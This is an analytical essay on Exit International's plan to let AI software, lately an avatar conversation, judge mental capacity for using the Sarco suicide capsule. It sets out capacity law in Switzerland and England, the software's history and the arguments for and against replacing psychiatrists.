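# AI assessment of mental capacity for the Sarco suicide capsule

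## The capsule, the organisation and what mental capacity means

Exit International, a right-to-die organisation, has proposed that software should decide whether a person has the mental capacity to use its Sarco capsule, in which the occupant presses a button to cause their own death. The software would replace the assessment now made by a psychiatrist or another doctor, and only people it judged to have capacity could use the capsule.

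### Exit International and the Sarco

Philip Nitschke, an Australian physician, founded Exit International in 1997. The year before, he had become the first doctor to help a patient die under a voluntary euthanasia law. The law, in Australia's Northern Territory, was short-lived and covered only the terminally ill. Medical bodies and religious groups opposed it, and its repeal had a lasting effect on him. Farrant reported in *The inventor of the 'suicide pod' says AI should decide who can* (2026) that Nitschke first supported physician-assisted dying for the sick and later came to regard ending one's own life as a human right, whether or not the person is ill. He still requires that the person be an adult with mental capacity. He calls his wider aim demedicalisation, which means taking doctors out of both the decision and the act.

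The only person to have used the Sarco by January 2026 was a 64-year-old woman, who died in Switzerland in September 2024. Her death led to several arrests and a criminal investigation. According to Nitschke, as relayed by Futurism, the AI component was not working at the time and a Dutch psychiatrist assessed her in the traditional way. The design of the test has also changed, from the online screening that Euronews described in *The Sarco suicide pod aims to take assisted dying out of doctors'* (2021) to a conversation with an AI character in 2026. Every version has still required a capacity check before a person can use the capsule, and Nitschke does not argue for access without one. The dispute is over who or what should do the checking, and it is hard to follow without some idea of what mental capacity means.

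### Mental capacity and the four abilities

Mental capacity, which much of the medical literature calls decisional capacity, is the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. The usual way of breaking it down was developed for decisions about medical treatment, not suicide. *Legal and Ethics Considerations in Capacity Evaluation for Medical Aid in Dying* (2024), a review in an American journal of psychiatry and law, traces it to a model that Paul Appelbaum and Thomas Grisso proposed in 1988. By then, American medicine had moved from doctors deciding for patients to patients deciding for themselves, and doctors needed a way to tell which patients were able to.

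The model has four parts, which Kupsch, Gather and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of decisional capacity*, call understanding, appreciation, reasoning and evidencing a choice. A man with a progressive neurological disease who asks for help to die can serve as an example.

*Understanding* is the ability to take in the information relevant to the decision. The man would need to grasp what his disease is and how it will probably develop, what treatment and palliative care could do about it, and that death is final.

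*Appreciation* is the ability to apply that information to oneself. Suppose the man can recite all of it correctly, including how much relief palliative care brings to people with his disease, but is convinced that none of it applies to him, because he is being punished and no treatment can work on a man who deserves his pain. He understands the information but does not appreciate it. In practice, assessors can have trouble telling such a delusion from a bleak view that may be accurate, such as the man's judgement that the available treatment would probably not help him enough to make his life worth living to him.

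*Reasoning* is the ability to weigh options by their consequences in a logically consistent way. Suppose the man most wants to be at his daughter's wedding in the spring and accepts that he will probably be well enough to go, yet he asks to die in the winter and cannot explain how the two wishes fit together. That would count against him on this criterion, but the assessor's dislike of his conclusion would not.

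*Evidencing a choice*, the simplest of the four, means that the man can communicate a decision. If in the morning he asks to die, in the afternoon he asks for his next hospital appointment, and he cannot say which he wants, he has not yet made a choice that another person could respect.

Critics have long complained that this view of decision-making is too intellectual. Kupsch and colleagues cite critics who want the assessment to cover values, emotions and social circumstances as well. Swiss medical ethics has moved partly in that direction, and the Swiss Academy of Medical Sciences' *FAQ on assisted suicide* lists emotional, motivational and volitional factors as relevant alongside cognitive ones. The complaint is strongest for depression. A depressed person may understand the facts and reason from them quite well while the illness has made every alternative unappealing, and it is not obvious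 which of the four abilities, if any, has then failed.

A second difficulty comes from the model's medical origin. Appreciation, in the standard wording, means acknowledging one's illness and treatment options, but Nitschke would open the capsule to adults who have no illness, and it is unclear what they would have to appreciate. A judgment of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, quoted by 39 Essex Chambers (2024), a set of English barristers, offers something like an answer, because its requirements also make sense for a healthy person. Under the judgment, a free decision to die requires that the person know the alternatives to suicide, assess the consequences of each, and decide with knowledge of all the relevant circumstances.

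A stranger problem remains, which Ruck Keene (2025), a barrister who specialises in capacity law, credits to the psychiatrist Gareth Owen in *Capacity, decisions to end one's own life, and the Terminally Ill Adults*. In an ordinary capacity assessment, the assessor describes the options, such as treatment A and treatment B, and tests what the person does with the descriptions. When the decision is to die, the options are living and not living, and nobody can describe not living as an experience. Ruck Keene concludes that assessors cannot test the person's abilities in the usual way. The argument is a good one, but it may apply too broadly. A patient who refuses life-saving treatment also chooses not living, and as Ruck Keene records, English courts accept that people can have the capacity to do that. In a 2004 case, they also accepted that a person could have the capacity to travel to Switzerland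 for an assisted suicide. The argument's more modest lesson is that most of what assessors can test is what the person knows and believes about the life they would otherwise have.

### One decision, at one time

Mental capacity is specific to a decision and a time. The man with the neurological disease might be able to choose who looks after his money but unable, in the same week, to decide whether to die. A finding can also go out of date, because capacity can be lost and regained with changes in infection, medicines, exhaustion and mood.

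In July 2024, Swissinfo reported, Exit International and The Last Resort, the Swiss organisation working with it, called off what would have been the Sarco's first use, citing concern about the deteriorating mental health of the woman who was to use it. The organisers no longer thought it safe to rely on any earlier conclusion about her. Owen, Ruck Keene and Sleeman (2025), in *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill*, raise the same problem for legal drafting, noting that a person can have capacity at every stage of an approval process and lack it at the moment of the act.

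Capacity is also easy to confuse with sanity, and Nitschke's requirement that users be "of sound mind" encourages the confusion. A psychiatric diagnosis does not by itself show that someone lacks capacity. The Swiss Academy of Medical Sciences considers it discriminatory to refuse assisted suicide to people with mental disorders solely because of their diagnosis, though it adds that suicidality is a treatable symptom of many such disorders and that capacity is particularly hard to assess in people who have them. The Mental Capacity Act 2005, the general capacity law of England and Wales, forbids treating people as unable to decide merely because their decision is unwise.

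Freedom from pressure is separate from capacity. Someone may understand, appreciate and reason well, and still ask to die because a relative has made them feel like a burden. Swiss guidelines address this by listing the absence of external pressure as a requirement alongside capacity. English law has more difficulty, because under the 2005 Act an inability to decide counts only if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain causes it. A person whose judgement has given way under someone else's influence may therefore still have capacity in law. Owen and colleagues say they could find no amendment that would fix this without changing the model of capacity altogether. A person can therefore correctly pass a capacity test, whoever runs it, and still not be acting freely.

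### The presumption of capacity, and why many would drop it here

In everyday medicine, patients do not have to prove their capacity. The Swiss Academy of Medical Sciences' *Medical-ethical guidelines* (2019) presume that patients have capacity and call for an assessment where there are reasonable doubts. The English Act likewise presumes capacity unless someone establishes that it is lacking. This presumption protects people, especially those who are old or disabled, from having to earn the right to run their own lives.

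Many writers want an active check of capacity for everyone who asks to die. Owen and his co-authors, who take no position on whether assisted dying should be legal, explain why most clearly. They commented on a bill for England and Wales that would have applied the 2005 Act to assisted dying. Under that Act, an assessor who could not resolve a doubt about someone's capacity would have had to conclude that the person had it. The Act would also have imposed a duty to help the person reach the decision to end their life. Both rules are sensible in a hospital or a care home, where a finding of incapacity leads to someone else deciding in the person's best interests. Nobody can make a best-interests decision that another person should have an assisted suicide, so the process that normally accompanies the presumption of capacity is missing. They proposed that the bill should state explicitly that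 capacity is not presumed and that the assessor must be satisfied that the person has it.

That bill never became law. The House of Commons rejected a reintroduced version by 286 votes to 270 in September 2026 (Mondaq, *Assisted Dying Bill Falls At Second Reading*, 2026). Unlike the bill, Jersey's assisted dying legislation has a capacity test designed specifically for assisted dying, according to *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill CLADD briefing June 2026* (Owen, Ruck Keene and Sleeman, 2026).

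European human rights law also points towards an active check of capacity. In *Haas v Switzerland* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights recognised a person's right to decide how and when to die, provided they can reach that decision freely and act on it. It also held that states must prevent a suicide if the person has not decided freely and with full understanding. Ruck Keene finds it very difficult to see how a presumption of capacity could be compatible with that duty. *The various forms of euthanasia and their position in law* (2026), from Switzerland's Federal Office of Justice, puts protection first by giving helpline numbers before it explains the law: 143 for anyone in Switzerland with suicidal thoughts, and 147 for children and young people.

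Some scholars hold that the standard of capacity for assisted dying should be the same as for any other medical decision. *Legal and Ethics Considerations in Capacity Evaluation for Medical Aid in Dying* replies that this view comes mostly from people who argue that the law should treat psychiatric and physical illness alike, and that one can accept equal treatment of the two and still want a different standard for a decision to die. The reply seems sound, but a stricter rule still leads to errors. An assessor can make a wrongful pass, judging that a person has capacity when they lack it, or a wrongful refusal, judging that a person lacks capacity when they have it. When doubts remain, a presumption of capacity leads to a pass and a requirement of proof leads to a refusal, so requiring proof means refusing some people who are able to decide. Those who favour proof accept this because a person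 wrongly refused is still alive and can ask again, although a refusal is a serious matter for someone in great suffering.

### What Switzerland requires, and where doctors come in

Switzerland matters here because it is where the capsule has been used and because its law asks for unusually little. There is no statute on assisted suicide as such, only Article 115 of the criminal code, which punishes people who help with a suicide for selfish reasons. Hotz (2026), in *The Swiss legal system on advance requests for assisted suicide*, sets out three conditions for a lawful assisted suicide:

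- the person who dies has capacity;
- that person carries out the final act;
- the helper has no selfish motive.

The requirements do not include illness, suffering or old age. According to the Swiss Academy of Medical Sciences, if the person lacks mental capacity, the death does not qualify as a suicide, and those who helped could be prosecuted for intentional homicide.

Practice is stricter than the criminal code. In its guidelines, the Academy also requires intolerable suffering from a medically definable disease or impairment, and since 2021 it has stated explicitly that assisted suicide for healthy people is not ethically justifiable. It asks doctors to exclude incapacity "particularly carefully". Switzerland had 1,729 assisted suicides in 2023, according to Hotz. Most Swiss assisted suicides go through private organisations that follow their own detailed rules.

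Doctors prescribe the lethal drug and confirm the person's capacity, Nitschke said in an interview for Swissinfo's *Sarco suicide capsule hopes to enter Switzerland*. They are not usually present at the death. Only a physician can legally issue the prescription. The capacity check has a less direct basis. Hotz explains that organisations have a doctor assess the person to avoid a conviction under Article 115. That doctor need not be a psychiatrist, although talk of replacing psychiatrists suggests otherwise. Similarly, all 11 US jurisdictions that permitted assisted dying in 2024 had one or two physicians assess capacity, and nine required a mental health professional only in narrower circumstances.

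A device that needs no prescription removes the first of these roles. Hotz notes that Swiss law does not specify the means of an assisted suicide and mentions the Sarco as an example, although the Swiss authorities have called the capsule incompatible with the law on other grounds. The Academy attaches its condition about suffering to the act of prescribing, reasoning that a doctor who supplies the means contributes directly to the death and so must be able to comprehend why the person wants it. If there is nothing to prescribe, no doctor has to reach that view. A doctor then acts as gatekeeper, the person or thing that decides whether someone may go on to a life-ending act, only at the capacity check, where Exit International wants to use software.

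## What Exit International proposed, and what has been built

Exit International has been describing some form of software to control access to the Sarco since 2017, and has changed the description several times. Journalists tend to call all of it "the AI test", but the organisation has described three different checks. The simplest is a confirmation, in which the person answers a question on a program about whether they know what the button does. The second is a questionnaire, in which the software scores the answers and turns away anyone who scores too low. The third is a conversation, the only check that clearly needs what most people now mean by AI. The software would choose questions based on the person's earlier answers and then judge their capacity, roughly as a psychiatrist does.

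### From the laptop to the online questionnaire

The confirmation is the oldest of these. In 1996 Nitschke's patient used a laptop program called Deliverance. Vice's *‘Dr Death’ Has a New Machine That’s Meant to Disrupt the Way* presents it as the start of a twenty-year journey towards the capsule. The program showed a short series of questions, and the patient had to answer yes to each before it would continue, with the last yes as the final step.

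The Northern Territory's law still required a doctor's consent, as Euronews notes, so the patient was assessed before using Deliverance, and the program itself decided nothing about them. Of the four abilities, the program dealt with evidencing a choice, and did so fairly well because the patient had to make the same choice several times. For understanding, it recorded only the patient's claim to understand, and someone who has badly misunderstood their prognosis will answer yes as readily as someone who understands it.

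Exit International proposed the questionnaire along with the capsule in late 2017, and early descriptions of the design also included a later confirmation. Boing Boing (2017), relaying a Newsweek report, described an online "mental questionnaire" and a four-digit code, given to those who passed, that would open the capsule door. The popular science site IFLScience, covering a virtual-reality display of the capsule, added that the code would be valid for 24 hours and that the user would have to confirm the decision again after entering it. A post on Oxford University Press's blog describes the same sequence.

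In Vice's December 2017 interview *A Doctor Built a Machine That Helps People Die*, Nitschke said that the online questionnaire would establish whether someone was of sound mind, and that AI would one day do this faster and more accurately than a doctor. Asked about depression, he said that depressed people would have to pass like everyone else, that many can still understand that death is permanent, and that anyone too depressed or too ill to know what they were doing would fail. He conceded that this was a grey area, but considered it no more so than the tests psychologists already use.

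That reply is the nearest thing to a pass mark in the early accounts, and it is low by the standard of the four abilities. Knowing that death is permanent is only one part of understanding. The man in the earlier example who believes that he is being punished knows that death is permanent, but he lacks appreciation. A form with fixed questions could easily miss that, because he can get every factual item right. Reasoning is also hard to assess with a form, which can record the reasons a person gives but can't be used to explore how two of them fit together. The questions may have been better than Nitschke's reply suggests, but Exit International does not appear to have released them.

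### The plan for AI screening

In December 2021 Nitschke told Swissinfo that Exit International wanted an AI screening system to establish capacity, though the "original conceptual idea" was still an online test that produced an access code. The 24-hour limit does not appear in that interview or in one he gave to Euronews the same month. He told Euronews that the AI belonged to the "next stage" of the project and would not be ready for the first uses in Switzerland. Swiss medical professionals would review the capacity of the early users. Later, both software and clinicians would assess each person.

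The fullest account of what the software was supposed to do is proto.life's *Assisted Suicide, on Demand* (2022). The person would work through an interactive program, taking one to two hours, and the program would reach a conclusion about capacity. A pass would again produce a code. (The article also gives a figure of less than 24 hours, but that is for the whole process and not for how long the code would last.) Nitschke said the criteria would come from guidelines that Cameron Stewart, a law professor at the University of Sydney, had published in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* in 2011. In proto.life's summary, the person must:

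- comprehend and retain information about the decision, including the risk of failure and the effect on other people;
- explain why they reached it;
- show that nobody has unduly influenced them;
- pass the Mini-Mental State Examination, a short test of cognitive function used mostly with older people.

The first two correspond fairly closely to understanding and reasoning. The third, freedom from pressure, goes beyond capacity. It is also the hardest for a program to check, because the applicant's word may be the only evidence, and the person applying the pressure could be in the same room.

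The Mini-Mental State Examination tests things like knowing the date and recalling a few words. It can detect dementia or confusion, but it does not measure the capacity to make any particular decision, and a severely depressed person may do well on it. The summary lists no separate item for appreciation, although a good question about why someone wants to die might reveal it.

Nitschke also wanted the test to give the same result if the person took it again later. This is a reasonable requirement for a measuring instrument, but a person's capacity can change. A different result a week later might be a software error or might correctly reflect a change in the person's condition, and repeating the test would not show which. A stable result would not show that the original verdict was right, either.

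Nitschke said that people would at first still talk to a psychiatrist, and that Exit International could give them the code if the psychiatrist agreed. The code only unlocks the capsule, so it works just as well when a person makes the decision. He also said that the first version of the software would run on its own processor, away from the internet, to guard against malfunction and hacking. This seems inconsistent with the same article's description of a test that people could complete online, unless the two belonged to different stages.

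Proto.life's account calls for some caution because it reports that a Swiss medical review board had approved the capsule. Swissinfo had already corrected a similar misunderstanding, caused by its own headline, by clarifying that Exit International had only a legal opinion that it had commissioned itself. Proto.life's design details are more reliable, as most of them come from Nitschke's own statements to the magazine, but they describe a plan for software that was still being developed.

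Separately from the software's assessment, the plan required anyone without a serious physical illness to have "significant life experience", which meant being over 50. Nitschke had told Vice in 2017 that this age was "quite random". His organisation had adopted it for its publications after American criticism in 2011 about suicide among young people, but he himself thought an adult of sound mind should qualify. In 2026 he spoke to Farrant simply of adults with mental capacity, so it is unclear whether the age rule still applies.

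### The questions inside the capsule

The AI screening was still only a plan, but the confirmation had become part of the capsule. *The messy morality of letting AI make life-and-death decisions* (Heaven, 2022) reported on the third prototype as Nitschke was finishing its tests in Rotterdam. The person inside must answer three questions: who they are, where they are, and whether they know what will happen when they press the button. Nitschke had described the same sequence less exactly to Swissinfo in 2021, saying that the person lies down, answers "a number of questions" and may then press the button in their own time.

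This is close to what Deliverance did on the laptop. Neither account mentions software that grades the answers or explains what would happen if someone gave a confused one. Nitschke also told Swissinfo that Exit International had commissioned a camera to let the person communicate with people outside, and that the person's informed consent had to be recorded. The questions may therefore have been meant largely as evidence for anyone who investigated the death.

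The three questions would still have some value as a check. Doctors use questions about identity and place to detect acute confusion, and asking them at the last moment partly addresses the problem Owen and colleagues raised, that a person may lose capacity just before the act. The answers might reveal that someone had become delirious since the assessment. But the man who thinks he deserves his pain would answer all three without difficulty, because the questions test only a small part of understanding and do not test reasoning or appreciation.

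The AI screening played no part in the capsule's only use, in September 2024. Exit International relied on a psychiatrist instead, almost seven years after it first described an online test, so the woman's death provides no evidence about the software. According to Futurism, Nitschke told the Daily Mail that the traditional method was "talking to a psychiatrist for five minutes, and we did that". He may have meant this more as a dig at psychiatry than as a record of how long the assessment took.

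### The avatar test

The version Nitschke described in January 2026 is the first in which the software would judge capacity from a conversation. The user would talk with an avatar, a conversational AI character, about the issues it raises. "And the avatar will then decide whether or not it thinks you've got capacity," he told Farrant. Passing the test would activate the capsule for 24 hours. If the person had not used it by then, they would have to retake the test.

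The effect of passing the test has also changed slightly. In earlier versions, the person received a code. In the 2026 accounts, passing turns on the "power to switch on the Sarco", as quoted by Futurism. Thubron, in *The Swiss suicide pod now uses AI to decide who can end*, takes this to mean that the test is linked to the capsule itself. If so, the software's result would act directly on the capsule, leaving no obvious place for the 2022 arrangement, in which Exit International could provide a code based on a psychiatrist's judgment.

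A conversation could in principle test all four abilities because, unlike a fixed questionnaire, it allows questions that depend on the person's earlier answers. The assessor could establish what the man with the neurological disease knows about palliative care, ask why he thinks it would not help him, and follow up when he starts to talk about punishment. The assessor could also ask how he reconciles his wish to die in the winter with his wish to attend a wedding in the spring.

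In the interviews of January 2026, Nitschke named no criteria for the avatar's decision, so outsiders cannot tell whether the avatar test retains any of Stewart's guidelines. He also described the test in two different ways. To the Daily Mail he spoke of "your little test online with an avatar", which a person can pass, and to Farrant he spoke of a more open discussion. An animated face reading out a fixed list of questions would fit the first description, and it would have the same limits as the 2017 questionnaire, however natural it sounded. Both could also be imprecise descriptions of the same program.

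The 24-hour window is meant to stop an out-of-date pass from opening the capsule, which is sensible, but it does not deal with changes in capacity within the day. It also puts a deadline on an irreversible decision, which seems strange and which the published descriptions do not discuss. Assisted dying laws commonly set a minimum wait between a request and a death so that people have time to change their minds, whereas Exit International's window sets a maximum. A person who hesitates has to act before it closes or take the test again. The organisation could add a waiting period before the window opens, but none of these accounts includes one.

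### "Finished", and not independently validated

In the Daily Mail interview, published in January 2026 and quoted by the Indian broadcaster NDTV, Nitschke said the artificial intelligence "hadn't been finished, but is now finished". The same month, Farrant reported him as saying that early versions were already functioning but that nobody had independently validated them.

Both accounts can be true if "finished" means that the program can hold the whole conversation and produce a verdict. Such a program could still be wrong about a large share of the people who use it. Validation would require someone other than the developers to compare its verdicts with a reference standard, the judgement treated as correct when measuring a test's accuracy. Farrant's version deserves more weight because it is more specific and includes an admission that was unhelpful to Nitschke's case.

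The two interviews also differ on whether a psychiatrist would see the first people to take the avatar test. According to NDTV, future users would take it instead of having a traditional psychiatric evaluation, but Nitschke told Farrant that, for now, he hoped to run the AI assessments alongside psychiatric reviews. This discrepancy matters more than the other, because a psychiatrist might notice if the software wrongly passed someone, and nobody else would be checking.

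Some of the coverage gets the timeline wrong. The headline of Thubron's article says the capsule "now" uses AI, but the text describes one use of the capsule, with a psychiatrist's assessment, and a future capsule with the software built in. Futurism says Nitschke stumbled on the idea of AI assessment while designing that future capsule, although he had been talking about it since 2017. There appear to have been no public reports since January 2026 of the avatar test being demonstrated, trialled or used to clear anyone for the capsule.

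### The capsule for two people

The software is meant for a larger capsule called the "Double Dutch", designed for couples who want to die together. According to NDTV, the AI would assess the capacity of both occupants, and the device would activate only if both pressed their buttons at the same time. LADbible reported in January 2026, from the Daily Mail interview, that most of the parts had been printed. The Swiss authorities still had the original capsule.

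Nitschke's interest in couples goes back to the Northern Territory. He told Euronews in 2021 that the requirement for a doctor's consent had caused problems there when one member of a lifelong couple fell ill and the other, who was healthy, wanted to die at the same time. With the Double Dutch, the software would have to assess such couples. The healthy partner would have no illness to appreciate, so the software would need to examine whether that person had a realistic view of life as a widow or widower. Nitschke has not described how it would do this.

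The two buttons give each person a veto, which protects against one of them acting while the other hesitates. They protect much less against one partner influencing the other. The buttons work the same way for a woman who has made up her own mind and one who cannot bear to disappoint her husband, and a capacity test might correctly pass both. The 2022 plan required evidence that nobody had unduly influenced the applicant, a requirement that would matter most in a capsule for couples, but the published accounts of the Double Dutch do not include it. They also do not cover whether the partners would take the test separately, which seems a minimum safeguard, or what each would be told if only one passed.

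### What Exit International has not published

Almost everything publicly known about the avatar test comes from Nitschke's interviews. Exit International does not appear to have published any of the following:

- **The model.** It has not named the AI system behind the avatar, or said whether the system runs on the organisation's own computers, as the 2022 plan promised, or on another company's.
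- **The training data.** Nobody outside can tell whether the developers used real capacity assessments, and if so whose, or relied on a general-purpose chatbot with written instructions.
- **The questions and criteria.** Without these, a comparison with the four abilities can only cover what a conversation might test.
- **The threshold.** The software must turn a conversation into a yes or a no, and where it draws the line determines how it trades wrongful passes against wrongful refusals.
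- **The error rates.** There are no figures for either kind of error, overall or for particular groups, although Nitschke accepts that AI assessments have shown bias.
- **The handling of repeat attempts.** It is not known whether a person who fails can try again, how soon, or whether a human being would hear about the earlier failure.

Repeat attempts increase the chance that the software will wrongly pass someone without capacity. Suppose that it did so on 5 per cent of attempts, and that attempts were independent. The chance of at least one wrongful pass in *n* attempts would then be 1 − 0.95ⁿ, or about 40 per cent for ten attempts. Real attempts by the same person would not be fully independent, so the true figure would probably be lower, but still higher than for a single test. Banning second attempts would not be a good answer, because it would make every wrongful refusal permanent and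 ignore the fact that people can regain capacity. Some rule on repeat attempts is unavoidable, since anyone who passes and then lets the 24-hour window pass has to take the test again.

Exit International has long planned to give the capsule's design away so that people can produce their own. Euronews reported that the organisation's website said access would remain restricted even after someone had printed a capsule. Exit International does not seem to have explained how it would enforce a capacity check on a device it neither built nor controls.

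## The case for letting software decide

Outsiders cannot yet judge Exit International's software, but they can judge the argument for building it. Nitschke has made that argument in pieces, over years of interviews. In its strongest form it has five steps:

1. Every adult of sound mind has a right to a peaceful death at a time of their choosing, whether or not they are ill.
2. The only legitimate checks on that right are whether the person is an adult and whether they have mental capacity.
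3. Psychiatrists disagree about who has capacity, and they bring their own values to the judgement.
4. Software could apply one standard to everyone.
5. Software should therefore replace psychiatrists as the judge of capacity.

"Peaceful" is Nitschke's word, and nothing in the argument about who should judge capacity depends on whether his capsule provides such a death.

### Who has the right, and on what conditions

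In his 2018 essay *Here's Why I Invented A 'Death Machine'*, Nitschke called the first premise the human rights model, which offers a good death to any rational adult with "life experience". He contrasted it with a medical model that covers only the terminally ill, and saw no reason why people should have to be almost dead before they qualify. He wrote that most of Exit International's members are the "well elderly", who want a plan in case their health fails.

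Swanton (2018), in *Submission to the Select Committee on End-of-life Choices in the ACT*, made a more philosophical case. Swanton, who coordinated Exit International's chapter in the Australian Capital Territory, argued that people who have decided for decades what is right for their own lives should also decide how those lives end. He appealed to John Stuart Mill's principle that individuals are sovereign over their own bodies and minds. That principle protects people from interference, but it doesn't oblige anyone to provide them with a capsule. Nitschke claims more, telling Farrant that an adult with capacity who wants to die has "every right to have the means". The difference matters less here because Exit International wants to give its design away and is not asking a government to supply it. The argument for software depends only on the weaker claim that the state should not stop a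 willing supplier from helping a competent adult.

On the second premise, Nitschke says in Meaker's *The Doctor Behind the 'Suicide Pod' Wants AI to Assist* (2024), "You've got to be of sound mind and you've got to be an adult." He does not require a particular reason. Some people approach him because a husband or wife is terminally ill, and one woman told him that she did not want to live beyond 80. He told proto.life that he considered requests from people who saw no future for the planet just as respectable.

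Two checks are too few even by Nitschke's own criteria, because his 2022 plan also required freedom from undue influence, which a test of capacity alone does not cover. He could fix this by adding a third check, but the software would then have to detect coercion as well as incapacity.

Many supporters of assisted dying disagree with Philip Nitschke for reasons unrelated to software. Prospect's *My appointment with Dr Death* (2025) reports that Your Last Right, a coalition of Australian assisted dying societies, has opposed his platforms, and that the founder of Dying with Dignity Victoria called his views "aberrant". Someone who thinks only the terminally ill should have help to die would reject the capsule's proposed rules no matter how accurate the test became.

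### Taking doctors out

Demedicalisation has won more sympathy than any other part of Nitschke's programme. He told Swissinfo in 2021 that he wanted to remove "any kind of psychiatric review" and let the individual control the method. Dankwort, a researcher at West Virginia University, makes a related complaint about assisted dying laws in general, which almost everywhere rely on licensed medical professionals.

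One practical reason to remove doctors from the assessment is that it's hard to find any who are willing to do it. According to Prospect, Nitschke had to search all over Europe for someone to approve the capsule's first use. Meaker reports that another 371 people were applying to use it in Switzerland when the criminal investigation halted the process. A program could assess them all without a search for willing doctors. Swanton adds that the medical route is slow and cumbersome, and that people ill enough to qualify may lack the energy to get through it.

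Cost is a weaker reason. Nitschke told proto.life that an assisted death at a Swiss clinic cost about 10,000 francs and that the Sarco would cost a fraction of that. But the clinic's fee covers far more than a capacity assessment, so most of the saving would have to come from something other than the software. The Last Resort also offered its services free while still using a human assessor.

Nitschke also wants to relieve doctors. He told Meaker that he supports access to help with dying but does not see "why they should turn me into a murderer". Theo Boer, a professor of health care ethics who spent nine years reviewing assisted deaths for the Dutch government, has some sympathy with this view. He thinks society cannot load all its problems onto doctors, and that Nitschke's work, though "weird", contributes to a discussion the Netherlands needs about how heavily to involve them. James Giordano,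 a neuroethicist at Georgetown University, told proto.life that people may have a right to end their lives but have no right to impose that decision on an unwilling clinician. Using a program instead of a clinician would avoid that imposition.

However, the burden is probably heaviest where doctors administer the drug themselves. Swiss doctors are not usually present at the death, so replacing the psychiatrist with software would spare them only the assessment, which they can already decline.

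The last supporting reason is a kind of privacy. Nitschke argues that a machine would free people from "prejudiced" professionals who judge whether their reasons for dying are good enough. Having to defend a reason such as grief or a dread of extreme old age to a visibly disapproving stranger is a real burden. A program would still have to ask about reasons, because reasoning is one of the four abilities a capacity test assesses. It would not show disapproval, but its designers might have decided in advance to treat some answers as symptoms.

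Other commentators credit Nitschke with raising the right questions. Thaddeus Pope, a bioethicist at Mitchell Hamline School of Law, said in Hauser's *A 3-D Printed Pod Inflames the Assisted Suicide Debate* (2021), a New York Times article, that Nitschke was "illustrating the limitations of the medical model". Pope thought the capsule might matter less than any new approach legislators took because of it. Michael Cholbi, a University of Edinburgh philosopher who specialises in death and dying, called Nitschke a provocateur in comments to Meaker. He doubted that the Sarco would ever become normal but thought it raised important questions about people's right to suicide technologies. None of these commentators endorsed the software in their remarks, and Boer expressly defends gatekeepers, arguing that leaving assisted suicide to the market would be dangerous.

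Removing doctors can also create a legal problem. Chun (2022) points out in *Could Self-Operated Assisted Suicide Devices Be Coming to a Town near You?* that the US states that permit physician-assisted suicide limit it to the terminally ill, and that a death with no physician involved is unlikely to count as physician-assisted. A demedicalised death would therefore fall outside the laws that make assisted dying lawful there.

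### Whether the conclusion follows

Someone could accept the first four premises and still reject the fifth step. The third premise combines two complaints about psychiatrists, inconsistency and prejudice, which need different remedies.

Nitschke's evidence of inconsistency is mostly anecdotal. He told Farrant that he had seen the same patient visit three psychiatrists and get "four different answers", a joke that doesn't show how often clinicians disagree. If the disagreement is mostly random error, adding assessors would reduce it. If each psychiatrist reaches the right verdict 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the probability that a majority of three is right is 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or about 90 per cent. A real panel would probably do worse, because people with similar training make similar mistakes. It would also be slower and more expensive than one psychiatrist,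 which would make assessment harder to get.

A panel would do little to correct a prejudice its members share. Nitschke believes doctors tend to see a healthy person's wish to die as a cry for help from someone with an undiagnosed mental illness. If he is right, three psychiatrists might all agree and still be wrong. But some of what he calls preconception may be expertise, since suicidality is a treatable symptom of many mental disorders and a competent psychiatrist would take that into account.

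If the problem is the profession's outlook, people from other professions could assess capacity instead. The CLADD Research Group (2023), which studies complex life-and-death decisions, told a British parliamentary committee that the Court of Protection, which oversees the Mental Capacity Act, does not treat capacity as a purely medical matter. The court routinely draws on psychologists and social workers, and the group saw no obvious reason why assisted dying should always be different. Psychologists and social workers could assess applicants using written criteria, with a second person reviewing each decision. That would meet much of Nitschke's demand for demedicalisation without any software.

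A stricter libertarian might abolish the check, since it seems unfair to make anyone prove they have capacity if experts cannot agree about it. Nitschke, who described capacity to Farrant as a "nebulous quality", does not go that far, because he gives the right only to people of sound mind. But relying too heavily on this vagueness would also weaken his case for software. If nobody can say what capacity is, nobody can say whether a program has detected it, and the program could only give everyone the same unexplained verdict. In 2022 he planned to begin by comparing the software's results with those of an experienced psychiatrist, so he was still relying on the profession whose judgement he distrusts.

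*Ethical considerations for the use of artificial intelligence in medical decision making* (2023), a paper in a psychiatry journal, argues that even the best-trained people find capacity hard to assess, so an AI tool has a lower bar to clear than it would in reading chest X-rays. The paper nevertheless recommends AI in the near term for screening or as an aid to clinicians, and leaves open whether it could replace them. Nitschke conceded to Meaker in October 2024 that the technology was not nearly sophisticated enough yet to replace a medical assessment.

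A better argument for a single standard, which Nitschke does not seem to have made, is that applicants can otherwise approach any number of assessors until one agrees. If assessors differ widely, the one who agrees is likely to be among the most permissive. The Europe-wide search for an assessor may have had this effect, although the people who declined may have wanted nothing to do with the capsule. Using one program that recorded every attempt would prevent applicants from searching for a permissive assessor. A shared register of human assessments would too, but the differences between assessors would remain.

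### Whether the gatekeeper disappears

Nitschke told Meaker that software "gets around the idea that there needs to be some other person" standing in the applicant's way. But a program that can reject applicants still controls who gets access, and people decide what it will accept. Farrant quotes Angela Müller of AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that studies automated decision-making, making the general point that technology is never neutral because people develop, test and use it.

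People must still choose how confident the software has to be before it passes an applicant. Suppose the software estimates a probability *p* that an applicant has capacity. Let *W* be the harm of a wrongful pass and *R* the harm of a wrongful refusal. Passing the applicant carries an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *W*, and refusing carries an expected harm of *p* × *R*. To minimise expected harm, the software should pass an applicant only when *p* is greater than *W* / (*W* + *R*). Someone who thinks the two errors equally bad would set the threshold at 50 per cent, while someone who thinks a wrongful pass nine times worse would set it at 90 per cent. Data about capacity cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about values.

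Psychiatrists also have to weigh these harms, at least implicitly, but they do so one applicant at a time. Whoever sets the software's threshold weighs them once for all applicants, without meeting any. Under the current proposal, that would presumably be Exit International, which campaigns for wider access to suicide. A worried relative could reasonably object that the organisation has preconceived ideas of its own.

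Nitschke's best reply would be to admit that people still set the rule but argue that a published rule is less arbitrary than a personal verdict. Applicants would know the standard before they started. Critics could see how the designers had weighed the two errors and press them to change it, and a regulator or parliament could set the rule instead of Exit International. A psychiatrist's threshold may vary from patient to patient without the psychiatrist noticing. This is a good reply, and people prefer written laws to the discretion of officials for similar reasons.

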